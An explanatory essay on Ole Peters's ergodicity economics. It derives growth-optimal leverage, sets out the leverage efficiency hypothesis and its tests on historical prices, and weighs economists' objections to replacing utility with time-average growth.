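# Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity: Ole Peters's time-average approach to risk

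## Peters's derivation of optimal leverage from growth over time

Leverage is the ratio of an investor's holdings in a risky asset to their own wealth. An investor with half their money in cash and half in shares has a leverage of 0.5, and one who borrows as much as they own and puts everything into shares has a leverage of 2. Higher leverage raises the average return but widens the swings around it. Economists have mostly treated the right compromise as a matter of taste, determined by each investor's utility function, which describes how much any given level of wealth is worth to that person. In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, the physicist Ole Peters (2011) instead calculated the rate at which one investor's wealth grows over a long time and picked the leverage that maximizes this rate, without using a utility function. Ergodicity economics, the research programme that models choice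 as maximizing growth over time, began with this work.

### A coin toss with two averages

The usual introduction to the subject is a game that Peters describes in *The infamous coin toss*. A player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

Suppose each person in a large crowd starts with $100 and plays one round. Half end with $150 and half with $60, so their mean wealth is $105, and it grows by another 5% with every further round. This mean over all possible outcomes at one moment is the ensemble average, which probability theory calls the expected value. Over a long run, a single player gets heads and tails about equally often, and one of each turns $100 into $90, whichever comes first. The player's time-average growth rate is therefore about -5.1% a round, because losing 10% every two rounds is equivalent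 to multiplying wealth by the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, each round.

Both figures are correct. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents. Only about 14 in 100 players have more than they started with, which requires at least 56 heads. A very small number of players with long lucky runs hold nearly all the money.

Physicists call a quantity ergodic when the two kinds of average agree. The idea goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann's work on thermodynamics in the 1870s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's notice of a 2025 textbook on ergodicity economics. This section uses the definition from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014), which calls an observable ergodic if its expected value is constant and its average over time converges to that value with probability one. In the coin game, the change in the logarithm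 of wealth is ergodic, though wealth itself is not. Each toss changes the logarithm by either 0.405 or −0.511, and the average change is −0.053 whether taken across players or across rounds.

A player who can bet only part of their wealth can do much better. If the player stakes a fraction f of current wealth each round, one head and one tail together multiply wealth by (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f), which equals 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f². This is largest at f = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Long-run growth is zero at f = 0.5 and negative above it. The expected gain, however, rises in proportion to the stake up to f = 1, so a player who maximizes expected wealth bets everything. Betting the fraction that maximizes long-run growth is called the Kelly criterion, after John L. Kelly, who published it in 1956.

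### The 2011 derivation

Share prices do not move by tosses of one coin, and Peters works with the standard continuous model of them, geometric Brownian motion. In each short interval dt the price p changes by

dp = p(μ dt + σ dW),

where μ is the drift, σ the volatility, and dW a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. The shocks are percentages of the current price, so they compound, as the coin's do. If one divides by p and averages over all possible shocks, the random part cancels and the growth rate is μ. This is the ensemble-average growth rate.

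To follow one investor it is easier to use the logarithm of the price, because successive growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. Here ordinary calculus goes wrong. For a small change x, the logarithm of 1 + x is approximately x − x²/2, and for a smooth path the squared term is too small to matter. A random path is rougher: x² averages σ² dt, which is of the same order as the drift. Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, keeps the squared term and gives

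d ln p = (μ − σ²/2) dt + σ dW.

The correction is the continuous version of the fact that a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original money.

Peters then obtains both growth rates from a single estimator, and this is the part of the paper that gives the correction a meaning. Take N independent copies of the investment and run each for a time T. Average the final wealth over the copies, take the logarithm of that average, and divide by time:

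g(T, N) = (1/T) ln ⟨p(T)/p(0)⟩, with the brackets denoting the mean over N copies.

If N goes to infinity while T stays fixed, the mean becomes exp(μT) and the estimator gives μ. If instead N = 1 and T goes to infinity, the estimator equals μ − σ²/2 plus a noise term, σW(T)/T. Since W(T) typically grows only as the square root of T, the noise goes to zero and the estimator converges to μ − σ²/2. The two limits therefore do not commute, and their difference, σ²/2, is the amount by which the growth rate of average wealth exceeds the long-run growth rate of one person's wealth.

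If one took the logarithm of each copy's wealth before averaging, both limits would give the same value, μ − σ²/2. Daniel Bernoulli did this in 1738, using the logarithm as a utility function, and in Peters's reading that choice long obscured the problem with the ensemble average. *Ergodicity Breaking in Geometric Brownian Motion* (Peters and Klein, 2013) later extended the analysis to finite times and finite numbers of copies.

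Leverage now enters by substitution. An investor with leverage l holds l times their wealth in the risky asset and the rest, which is negative if they borrow, at the riskless rate r. The drift of the whole portfolio is r + l(μ − r), where μ − r is the excess drift, and its volatility is lσ. The time-average growth rate is therefore

g(l) = r + l(μ − r) − l²σ²/2.

The benefit of leverage grows in proportion to l and the cost grows with its square, so the curve is a parabola with a single peak. Setting its slope, (μ − r) − lσ², to zero gives the optimal leverage:

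l_opt = (μ − r)/σ².

We can check this against the coin. Its two outcomes are 1.05 plus or minus 0.45, so the mean gain is 5% and the standard deviation is 45%. This gives 0.05/0.45² ≈ 0.247, very close to the exact answer of 0.25.

For an example closer to a stock market, Peters takes a riskless rate of 5% a year, an excess drift of 5% and a volatility of 18%. Optimal leverage is then 0.05/0.0324, or about 1.54. The table below shows the resulting growth rates. Its last column gives the time the trend in an investor's wealth takes to equal one standard deviation of the noise, l²σ²/g(l)².

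| Leverage | Ensemble-average growth per year | Time-average growth per year | Years until the trend matches the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.4% | 4.6 |
| 1.54 | 12.7% | 8.9% | 9.8 |
| 2 | 15.0% | 8.5% | 17.9 |
| 4 | 25.0% | −0.9% | about 6,100 |

Growth changes little near the optimum, and raising leverage from 1 to the optimum adds less than half a percentage point. At twice the optimum, about 3.09, the investor does no better than with cash, and at 3.88 growth reaches zero. With a leverage of 4, expected wealth after thirty years is about 1,800 times the starting sum, but the median investor has lost about a quarter of what they started with.

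Peters calls the period before the trend emerges gambling and the period after it investing. At a leverage of 1, the boundary is at 4.6 years, which is the time an investor needs to tell a growing portfolio from one that isn't growing. Peters notes that telling two growing portfolios apart takes far longer. With the same figures, it takes about 420 years for the optimally leveraged investor's expected lead in log portfolio value over the unleveraged investor to equal one standard deviation of the difference between them, so an investor may not be able to see the advantage of optimal leverage within a career, even though it is certain to win in the long run.

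### Why the Sharpe ratio cannot detect excess leverage

Fund managers commonly judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, the excess drift divided by the volatility. Leverage multiplies both by l, so the ratio doesn't change. In the example it is 0.05/0.18, or 0.28, at every leverage in the table, including the one at which the investor's wealth slowly shrinks toward zero.

The Sharpe ratio, S, is still useful in this framework for comparing assets. The highest growth rate achievable with leverage is r + S²/2, so an asset with a higher ratio is better, provided the investor then chooses the leverage well. The ratio doesn't determine how much leverage to use. William Sharpe knew this, and in 1966 he left the choice to the investor's feelings about risk. Peters adds that the ratio depends on the unit of time, so a ratio of 5 computed from yearly figures becomes 0.26 with daily ones. Optimal leverage,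 by contrast, is a pure number, and it shows whether to borrow (above 1) or hold cash (below 1).

Peters submitted the paper in February 2009, during the financial crisis, and applied its argument to managers' incentives. The ensemble-average growth rate rises with leverage without limit, so a manager who is paid for gains but bears none of the losses has reason to borrow far beyond the optimum. Peters suggested requiring managers to keep all their own wealth in the accounts they manage.

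### What Kelly, Merton and Thorp already had

The formulas were already known, and Peters did not present them as new. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a noisy private wire while bets are still open at even money. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, betting everything each time maximizes expected wealth but ends in ruin with probability one. Wealth grows fastest when the gambler stakes the fraction q − p, which is a fifth of the bankroll if the wire is right 60% of the time. Kelly was interested in communication theory, and he showed that the maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined it.

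Kelly also explained why he used the logarithm, and Peters later built on his reason: logarithms add up over repeated bets, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly wrote that the reason had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. As a counterexample, he described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximize the expected value of each bet, because his gains add instead of compounding.

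The mathematician Edward Thorp put the rule into practice, and Thorp (1997), *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, describes its use in card counting, sports betting and securities trading. Thorp (2006), *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, derives the continuous formula by dividing one bet into ever smaller steps. The 2006 paper includes the growth parabola, the optimum and the time needed for the trend to match the noise, in different notation from Peters's.

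Economists had reached a more general result by another road. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, asked how a person should divide wealth between a risky and a riskless asset to maximize the expected utility of lifetime consumption. For investors with constant relative risk aversion γ, a measure of how strongly they dislike proportional risk, the answer is

l = (μ − r)/(γσ²).

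Peters's optimum is Merton's rule with γ set to 1. (Merton writes 1 − γ for the γ used here.) The investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) gives a typical case, in which an excess return of 4%, a volatility of 16% and a γ of 3 put 52% of wealth in the risky asset. With Peters's market figures, an investor with γ = 3 would choose a leverage of 0.51, one with γ = 2 would choose 0.77, and one with γ = 1, whose utility is logarithmic, would choose 1.54.

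When leverage is constant, such an investor maximizes r + l(μ − r) − γl²σ²/2, which is the ensemble-average growth rate at γ = 0 and the time-average growth rate at γ = 1. In expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their utilities, and γ can take any value, depending on the person's preferences. A longer horizon does not push the choice towards γ = 1. Merton found the same constant share when he solved the problem for an infinite horizon.

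### Time in place of taste

Peters added a claim about why γ should be 1. *Optimal growth trajectories with finite carrying capacity* (2015), a study of the same growth problem, fairly describes his contribution as a new interpretation of the optimum that Thorp had obtained from the Kelly criterion.

Peters argues that expected value is a poor guide to leverage because it averages over many possible histories, and an investor lives through only one. High leverage raises the expected value because the investor becomes extremely rich in a few histories, but that wealth is unavailable to the investor in the others. Over time, the wealth of an investor who keeps reinvesting grows at the time-average rate. If two such investors hold different constant leverages in the same market, the one with the higher time-average growth rate will, with probability one, eventually move ahead and stay ahead,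 regardless of their risk preferences. The logarithm appears because wealth compounds. On this view, Bernoulli's utility function compensated for a problem caused by averaging across possible histories instead of over time.

Peters and Gell-Mann gave the claim its most general form. Someone evaluating a gamble must first specify how it repeats. If gains add, as with the weekly dollar, the change in wealth is the ergodic observable, and the person should maximize its expected value, as though utility were linear. If gains multiply, the ergodic observable is the change in the logarithm of wealth, and the person should act as though utility were logarithmic. With this method, they wrote, "we have no need for the concept of utility." They attributed what economists had read as a psychological trait to the person's circumstances, which others can observe.

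Peters is more careful in the 2011 paper, where he offers growth maximization as a null model, a default to adopt before knowing anything about the investor, and allows that personal preferences can improve on it. The mathematics supports this default much better than it supports abolishing utility. The fact that a strategy almost surely wins in the end does not by itself show that someone who has thirty years to invest, or who dreads losing half their savings on the way, ought to follow it. Kelly had conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. Economists have raised this objection and others against the stronger claim.

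The derivation also rests on assumptions about the market, most of which Peters lists. The investor reinvests everything and neither spends from the fund nor adds to it. Rebalancing is continuous and free, which is a strong assumption at any leverage other than 0 or 1. For example, an investor with $100 who borrows another $100 holds $200 of shares, a leverage of 2. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $180, of which $80 is the investor's own money. Leverage is now 2.25, and the investor must sell $20 of shares to get back to 2. The derivation also assumes that loans cost no more than the riskless rate. On Thorp's rough figures for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, borrowing at two percentage points above the riskless rate cuts optimal leverage from 2.22 to 1.33.

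The investor also has to know μ and σ. Drift is very hard to measure. Even a hundred years of data at 18% volatility leave a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, enough to move the optimal leverage of 1.54 by more than 0.5 in either direction. Overestimating the excess drift by a factor of two reduces growth more than underestimating it by the same factor. An investor who believes it is twice its true value, and uses the leverage that then seems optimal, earns only the riskless rate. Thorp therefore recommended staking between half and all of the calculated amount, because halving the stake gives up only a quarter of the maximum growth above the riskless rate.

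Real-world frictions mostly lower the optimal leverage, and Peters expected the formula to overstate it. The example's figures resemble those of the American stock market, but Peters doubted that anyone could beat the S&P 500 simply by borrowing to buy it. He guessed that the true optimum is close to 1, and *Leverage efficiency* (2011) turned this guess into a hypothesis about how markets work.

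## The hypothesis that markets drive optimal leverage towards one

If borrowing to buy an index fund reliably beat the index, many investors would do it, and their borrowing might remove the advantage. Peters sketched this idea in the closing discussion of the 2011 paper. Borrowing tends to make prices more volatile, because lenders demand more collateral when prices fall (a margin call) and some borrowers then have to sell. Higher volatility lowers optimal leverage, so heavy borrowing should eventually bring it down to 1, which Peters called a "possible attractor" for the market. The process could be slow, and optimal leverage could rise before it falls. Easy mortgages, for example, push up house prices, and rising prices keep defaults low. Houses then look like a safe investment that justifies still more borrowing, until volatility jumps.

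Peters wrote *Leverage efficiency* with Alexander Adamou, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, and they last revised it in 2020. A 2013 working paper by Adamou and Peters used the name "stochastic market efficiency" for the same idea. The hypothesis is that nobody without privileged information can beat the market by applying leverage. The familiar efficient market hypothesis is about the level of prices, which it takes to reflect all public information. Leverage efficiency is about how prices fluctuate. If optimal leverage, (μ − r)/σ², equals 1, then

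μ − r = σ².

An asset that outgrows cash on average must therefore fluctuate by a definite amount. Peters and Adamou infer that trading generates part of the volatility in markets, even without news. Geometric Brownian motion can't produce this result because it holds drift and volatility constant, so the argument for the result has to come from economics.

### The feedback and the limits on borrowing

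Suppose optimal leverage is 2. Investors borrow to buy shares, which raises share prices and lowers the return later buyers can expect. Money leaves safe bonds and deposits, so interest rates rise. Both effects reduce excess drift, while margin calls raise volatility, so optimal leverage falls. If optimal leverage is negative, investors borrow shares and sell them, and the same forces work in reverse.

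Peters and Adamou add a stability argument. If optimal leverage were above 1, everyone should invest more than they own, which is impossible because someone has to lend the money. If it were below 0, everyone should sell more shares than they own, which is also impossible because someone has to supply them. Between 0 and 1, neither problem arises. An investor at the optimum needs no loan and faces no margin calls, so the pressure that lowers optimal leverage from 2 stops at 1, and no similar pressure raises it from 0.5. Peters and Adamou call this range marginally stable. To single out 1, they argue that policymakers avoid conditions in which nobody has a reason to take business risks. They add that trading costs penalize every leverage except 0 and 1. The 2017 version of *Leverage efficiency* distinguished a weak hypothesis, that optimal leverage lies between 0 and 1, from a strong one,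 that it equals 1.

The stability argument has a gap. Every borrowed dollar must have a lender and every share must have an owner, but these limits on what investors hold don't determine which leverage would make their wealth grow fastest. Optimal leverage could be 3 in a market where nobody borrows, provided investors dislike the swings that borrowing would bring.

### The test on historical prices

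Peters and Adamou tested the hypothesis by calculating what one dollar would have become at each constant leverage, with daily rebalancing. Cash held earned the overnight rate at which American banks lend to one another, and cash borrowed was charged the same rate. A portfolio that fell to zero stayed there. The observed optimum is the leverage with the largest final sum. The table gives the results without trading or borrowing costs.

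| Risky asset and riskless rate | Period | Optimal leverage | Standard error | Excess drift per year | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 without dividends, overnight rate | 1927–2020 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.8% | 19% |
| Bitcoin, overnight rate | 2010–2020 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 180% | 110% |
| Berkshire Hathaway, overnight rate | 1980–2020 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 16% | 23% |
| Madoff's reported returns, overnight rate | 1990–2005 | 100 | 9 | 9.2% | 3% |
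| S&P 500 without dividends, ten-year bond yield | 1962–2020 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8% | 17% |
| S&P 500 with dividends, overnight rate | 1988–2020 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 8.3% | 18% |

Peters and Adamou chose Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, because of its exceptional growth, and expected its optimal leverage to be above 1. Bernard Madoff invented his returns to defraud investors. When Peters and Adamou included the costs of trading and borrowing, optimal leverage became 1.0 for both the S&P 500 and Bitcoin, and they concluded that the data support the hypothesis.

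The growth parabola fits these calculations well at moderate leverage and fails at the extremes. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by 20.47%, enough to bankrupt anyone with a leverage above 4.9. Bitcoin's worst day was enough to bankrupt anyone above 2.6. Sudden rises would have ruined short sellers at leverages below −6.0 in the S&P 500 and below −1.9 in Bitcoin. In geometric Brownian motion prices never jump, so an investor who rebalances continuously can't go bankrupt at any leverage.

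### How much the test can show

Even if the true optimum never changes, the optimum observed over T years varies around it by chance, with a standard error of 1/(σ√T). For the S&P 500 this is about 0.6 after 92 years, so an observed value of 1.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 2.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 2,800 years of data. Bitcoin is so volatile that ten years of data give a more precise estimate, but its observed optimum without costs is almost two standard errors above 1, a gap that Peters and Adamou themselves consider significant.

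They also show that the observed optimum varies widely over short periods and settles near 1 over long ones, which they call their central result. The settling is weak evidence, because averages over longer periods vary less whatever the true value is. Only the level at which the optimum settles bears on the hypothesis, and that level depends heavily on the choice of data. The index that includes dividends is more relevant, because shareholders receive them, and it gives an optimum of 2.7, but that series is short and begins just after the 1987 crash. Comparing shares with ten-year bond yields gives 0.6, though this calculation leaves out dividends and changes in bond prices.

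The result of exactly 1 depends heavily on the assumed costs. In the 2020 version, an investor loses 0.5% of the value of every trade (3% for Bitcoin) and pays 5 percentage points a year above the overnight rate to borrow. If loans cost an extra c a year, borrowing is worthwhile only when the excess drift is greater than σ² + c. The charge therefore moves the optimum to exactly 1 if it would otherwise lie between 1 and 1 + c/σ². At 19% volatility, a charge of 5 points moves every optimum between 1 and 2.4 to 1. Elm Wealth (2025) describes the same effect as a "kink" at 100% invested, but assumes a borrowing cost of 1.5 points, which would move only optima between 1 and about 1.4.

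For Bitcoin the trading charge matters more. By a rough calculation, rebalancing daily to keep a leverage of 1.5 means trading about 3% of one's wealth a day. At a charge of 3% of the amount traded, this costs over 30% of wealth a year, while the extra growth from a leverage of 1.5 is only about 15 percentage points. Because of costs, few real investors may be able to profit from borrowing, but that would be true in a wide range of markets, so it is little evidence that trading pulled the underlying optimum towards 1.

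*Justifying the Volatility of S&P 500 Daily Returns* (Brown, 2024) is the closest thing to an independent check, and it also extends the data beyond March 2020. Brown asked how volatile the index would have to be to stop funds with constant daily leverage from outperforming it. In data from December 1927 to September 2023, the best leverage ranged from 0.84 to 6.22 over thirty-year periods and from −1.4 to 10.3 over ten-year periods. Brown found that volatility had risen since 1960 but could rise noticeably further before leveraged funds stopped outperforming the index. The calculation leaves out interest on borrowed money, so these figures overstate the case for leverage. With interest-free borrowing and 2% inflation, Brown's formula gives an optimal leverage of 1 when volatility is about 41% a year.

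Economists had tested a related idea in the 1970s. Roll (1973), in *Evidence on the "Growth-Optimum" Model*, examined whether share returns behaved as they would if all investors maximized long-run growth. Fama and MacBeth (1974), in *Long-Term Growth in a Short-Term Market*, could not reject the hypothesis that such investors dominated the New York Stock Exchange. But they also found evidence that growth-optimal portfolios were riskier than the market portfolio, which suggests that optimal leverage was above 1.

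### What ordinary risk aversion would produce

Standard portfolio theory can also produce an optimal leverage of 1. By Merton's rule, an investor with relative risk aversion γ chooses a leverage of l_opt/γ. Suppose all investors are alike and every loan is a debt from one of them to another. Together they must hold exactly the whole market, so each has a leverage of 1, and prices adjust until

l_opt = γ.

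Investors with logarithmic utility would therefore produce an optimum of 1, and investors with γ = 3 would produce an optimum of 3. (If investors also hold government bonds, their average leverage is below 1 and the optimum is lower in proportion.) A market with an optimum of 3 can be stable. Its investors know that their wealth would grow faster with borrowed money, but they don't borrow, because they dislike the extra risk. Since they don't borrow, they face no margin calls that could start the feedback.

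Peters and Adamou could reply that investors differ. A few growth maximizers would borrow from the cautious majority, and if they reinvested everything they would almost surely come to own most of the wealth, which would move the optimum towards 1. This mechanism is reasonable, but it is slow and weakens as the optimum approaches 1. At 18% volatility and an optimum of 3, a growth maximizer's expected lead over an unleveraged investor takes about 31 years to equal the lead's standard deviation. At an optimum of 2 it takes about 120 years. The S&P 500 data cannot distinguish an optimum of 1 from one of 2, so they cannot show whether this process is complete or whether investors are just not very risk-averse.

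### The equity premium puzzle

Shares have long returned much more than safe bonds. In 1985 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott estimated that this difference, the equity premium, was an order of magnitude too large for standard theory to explain, as *One trade at a time* (2015) recounts. In their model the premium equals investors' risk aversion times the variance of consumption growth, a result that *Behavioral Finance* (2017) rederives and then extends. Total consumption changes little from year to year, so the model predicts a small premium unless people are extraordinarily risk-averse.

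In Peters and Adamou's view, leverage efficiency resolves the equity premium puzzle. They define the premium as the difference between the time-average growth rates of shares and cash, μ − r − σ²/2. Under leverage efficiency, this equals half the excess drift, μ − r. For the S&P 500 from 1927 to 2020, the observed premium was 2.0% a year and the predicted premium was 1.9%.

This agreement adds no new evidence, because by the growth formula the premium divided by the excess drift is 1 − 1/(2l_opt), which is close to one half whenever the observed optimum is close to 1. The calculation also leaves out dividends, which the returns in Mehra and Prescott's puzzle include. With dividends included, *Leverage efficiency* reports an observed premium of 6.4% and a predicted premium of 4.1% for 1988 to 2020.

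The mathematician Vladimir Vovk reached the same condition with a different argument and made a more modest claim for it. Vovk (2011), in *The efficient index hypothesis and its implications in the BSM model*, assumes that no trading strategy chosen in advance, and whose value cannot fall below zero, can be expected to beat the index by a large factor, such as ten. If the drift of the index were far from r + σ² over a long period, such a strategy would exist, so the drift must be close to that value. At 20% volatility, the premium, measured here as excess drift, should then be about 4%. Standard theory predicted at most 1%, and the observed figure was 6.05% for 1889–2010 and 5.17% for 1802–2010. Both observed figures are within Vovk's margins of error around 4%, which are about 3 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. Dividing the observed premiums by the variance gives an optimal leverage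 of 1.5 and 1.3. Vovk called the result a "partial solution" to the puzzle.

Even if the data fit the hypothesis perfectly, most of the equity premium puzzle would remain. The condition μ − r = σ² links the premium to volatility but determines neither, since a premium of 1% with a volatility of 10% satisfies it as well as 4% with 20%. A premium of 4% to 6% was never hard to explain for investors whose whole wealth rises and falls with the stock market, because at 20% volatility it requires a risk aversion γ of only 1 to 1.5. Mehra and Prescott were puzzled that people whose consumption is so steady should demand such a high premium for holding shares, and leverage efficiency doesn't deal with consumption.

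### Interest rates and fraud detection

Peters and Adamou also propose that central banks set the interest rate at μ − σ², so that investors have reason to invest fully but not to borrow. This rule gives 3.8% for the S&P 500 from 1927 to 2020. The 2017 version of the paper, with data from 1955, gave 5.3%. With dividends included, the figures for 1988–2020 imply a rate of about 8%, while the overnight rate averaged about 3% over that period. The rule also depends on the drift, μ, which is difficult to measure, and Peters and Adamou acknowledge that the choice of data and time scale is far from trivial.

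Peters and Adamou's proposal for detecting fraud relies on Madoff's results. His fund reported steady gains with a volatility of 3%, and its optimal leverage of 100 is eleven standard errors above 1. Because the fund reported monthly, they treat the fitted figures as unreliable and estimate an optimum of 200 to 300 with more frequent rebalancing. Such smooth returns are a warning sign, but a regulator could spot them without leverage efficiency. The distance from 1, in standard errors, equals (S − σ)√T, where S is the Sharpe ratio, σ is the volatility and T is the length of the record in years. Since S is about 3.1 and σ is 0.03, the test is almost the same as checking whether the Sharpe ratio is implausibly high.

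Using the test on individual assets also leads to a contradiction. Imagine an index of many shares, each with a volatility of 30%, whose movements partly cancel so that the index has a volatility of 18%. If leverage efficiency held for each share, each would have an excess drift of 9%, and so would the index. The optimal leverage of the index would then be 0.09/0.0324, or about 2.8, rather than 1, so leverage efficiency can't hold for both the shares and the index. Standard theory avoids the problem because a share's excess drift depends only on the risk it adds to the whole market. *A probability-free and continuous-time explanation of the equity premium and CAPM* (Vovk and Shafer, 2016) derives a rule of this kind from the assumption that the index is hard to beat. Under that rule, an honest asset whose price moves independently of the market has no excess drift, so its optimal leverage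 is 0, however volatile it is.

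## Economists' objections and the experiments on human choice

The S&P 500's record fits investors who maximize growth about as well as it fits mildly cautious investors, so we can't tell from prices whether growth should replace utility. Economists have disputed Peters's reasoning, and experimenters have tested whether people choose as growth maximizers would.

### What expected utility theory assumes

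In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters wrote that economic theory assumes that averages over possible outcomes equal averages over time, and called this "a pernicious error". In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied that expected utility theory doesn't make this assumption, because it only ranks probability distributions. An agent may face a choice only once, and calculating the average utility of each option doesn't involve other people or later rounds.

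Peters had objected that nobody gets to experience the average of what happens to their "multiverse clones". Doctor and colleagues reply that nobody needs to, because expected utility is a score for comparing options, and every decision under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that never happen. The usual justification of the theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in 1944, starts from consistency conditions on preferences, such as the condition that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The economists are right that expected utility can be used without anyone experiencing the average, and only the growth criterion requires an ergodic quantity.

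Peters (2020) replied on the next page of the journal. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) gives his side of the argument at greater length and holds that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". In the coin game, for example, a player with linear utility accepts every toss, although their actual utility shrinks over time. Peters and Adamou overstate their case when they claim that anyone who maximizes expected utility is certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the growth-optimal one. With the market figures from Peters's 2011 paper, an investor with a relative risk aversion γ of 3 chooses a leverage of 0.51, and their wealth grows at 7.1% a year in the long run. Their utility rises too, although their wealth could have grown at 8.9%.

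### When the two theories agree

Peters and Adamou also work out when maximizing expected utility and maximizing growth lead to the same choices. Suppose some increasing function v of wealth changes by independent random steps that always have the same distribution:

dv = α dt + β dW.

The growth rate of v is then α, whether averaged over time or over possible outcomes. A person whose utility function is v therefore maximizes long-run growth by maximizing expected utility. Peters and Gell-Mann had treated two examples, the linear and logarithmic cases.

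Itô's formula can also be used to start from a utility function and find the wealth dynamics that would make it growth-optimal. If γ is constant, the random part of the change in wealth x is βx^γ dW. Fluctuations are then the same size at every level of wealth for γ = 0, grow with the square root of wealth for γ = 0.5 (the square-root utility Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728), and are proportional to wealth for γ = 1. Peters and Adamou suggest that the situation a person believes they are in can be inferred from their observed utility function. On this reading, an investor with γ = 3 acts as though fluctuations in their wealth grew with the cube of their wealth.

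The reverse step, from dynamics to a utility function, does not always work. If wealth follows dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW, a suitable function exists only when

a(x) = b(x)(α/β + b′(x)/2)

for some constants α and β. Geometric Brownian motion meets this condition. But consider someone who earns a steady salary w and keeps all their savings in shares, so that a(x) = w + μx and b(x) = σx. The condition requires a(x) to be proportional to x, which the salary prevents. An ordinary saver is therefore outside the exact mapping.

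The mapping does not remove preferences from the theory either. In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) set out the conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the agent to maximize growth. Most are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Lawson adds that the agent ranks ways of building wealth by their long-run growth, which is an assumption about what people want.

### Long horizons and cautious investors

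Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton denied in the 1970s that everyone should want this. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, quotes their 1974 warning that the law of large numbers had "tempted various writers" to replace every investor's utility function with the logarithm. Toda, an economist at the University of California San Diego, solves the portfolio problem in Peters's setting and derives Merton's rule, under which the best leverage does not depend on the time horizon. The table uses the figures from Peters's 2011 example to show what is at stake over thirty years.

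| | Cash only | Leverage 0.51 | Leverage 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth, as a multiple of the start | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| Multiple that 1 investor in 20 falls short of | none below 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Guaranteed yearly growth that is equally good if γ = 3 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% |

An investor with γ = 3 would rather hold cash than use the growth-optimal leverage, however long the horizon. The chance that a leverage of 1.54 finishes ahead of a leverage of 0.51 is about 69% after thirty years and approaches 100% over longer periods. But the cases in which it finishes behind become more severe as they become rarer, and a cautious investor gives them great weight.

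Peters and Adamou answer that growth maximizers accumulate more than everyone else in the long run and come to dominate their environment. This may predict who will eventually be rich, but it gives a person saving for retirement little reason to accept the worse outcomes in the last column, especially since, as Lawson concedes, "life is pre-asymptotic".

### A three-round counterexample

Doctor and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the growth criterion seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so the person is certain to end with a thousandth of a cent. In each round, process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000, which leaves essentially nothing. B gives the person a 99.97% chance of ending with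 $10 million.

The growth rate is the average change per round in the base-10 logarithm of wealth. For process A, the change is −3 every round. For process B, the average is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. A therefore ranks higher by the growth criterion, although almost everyone would choose B.

Logarithmic utility also favors A, since the expected logarithm of final wealth is −5 under A and about −53 under B. So does any constant γ above 1, including the γ of 3 in the investment example, because all these utility functions fall without limit as wealth approaches zero. The example is therefore an objection to a whole class of standard utility functions as well as to Peters's approach. Expected utility theory can easily answer it, because a person may have a different utility function. With γ = 0.5, for instance, B is much better. A growth maximizer could also choose B by treating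 all sums below one cent as one cent, but this means admitting that the growth rate leaves out something the person cares about.

The example also shows that a growth rate can take a long time to match what a player experiences. The disaster in B happens once in 10,000 rounds on average, and B is more likely than not to be ahead of A until about round 6,900. By the measure Peters used in 2011 to separate gambling from investing, the trend in B takes about 11,000 rounds to grow as large as the noise. Peters and Adamou define the better process as the one that is almost certain to be ahead after a sufficiently long time. Three rounds are far too few for that, so their criterion gives no good reason to choose A here.

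### Whether the theory makes predictions

Toda argues mainly that ergodicity economics is not a science because it has produced few testable predictions. Toda also complains that the programme's papers seldom appear in economics journals and use harsh language, but neither complaint has much bearing on whether the theory is true.

Toda himself derives one prediction, that investors hold a leverage of (μ − r)/σ². Expected utility theory predicts only that leverage will be proportional to (μ − r)/σ², because γ isn't directly observable. Peters and Adamou add that a change in wealth dynamics should change a person's apparent utility function in a specified way, which an experiment can check. Peters's theory is therefore falsifiable, provided that the dynamics are determined independently of the choices. Otherwise, one could explain almost any behavior by choosing suitable dynamics.

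Toda's other challenge is harder to meet. It concerns a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income, and decides in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Economists can solve this problem once they specify the person's utility function, income and returns. Maximizing the growth of wealth gives no sensible answer about spending, since every dollar spent reduces growth. Doctor and colleagues similarly argue that people want steady consumption, with more money in the years when they are raising children, which a single growth rate can't represent.

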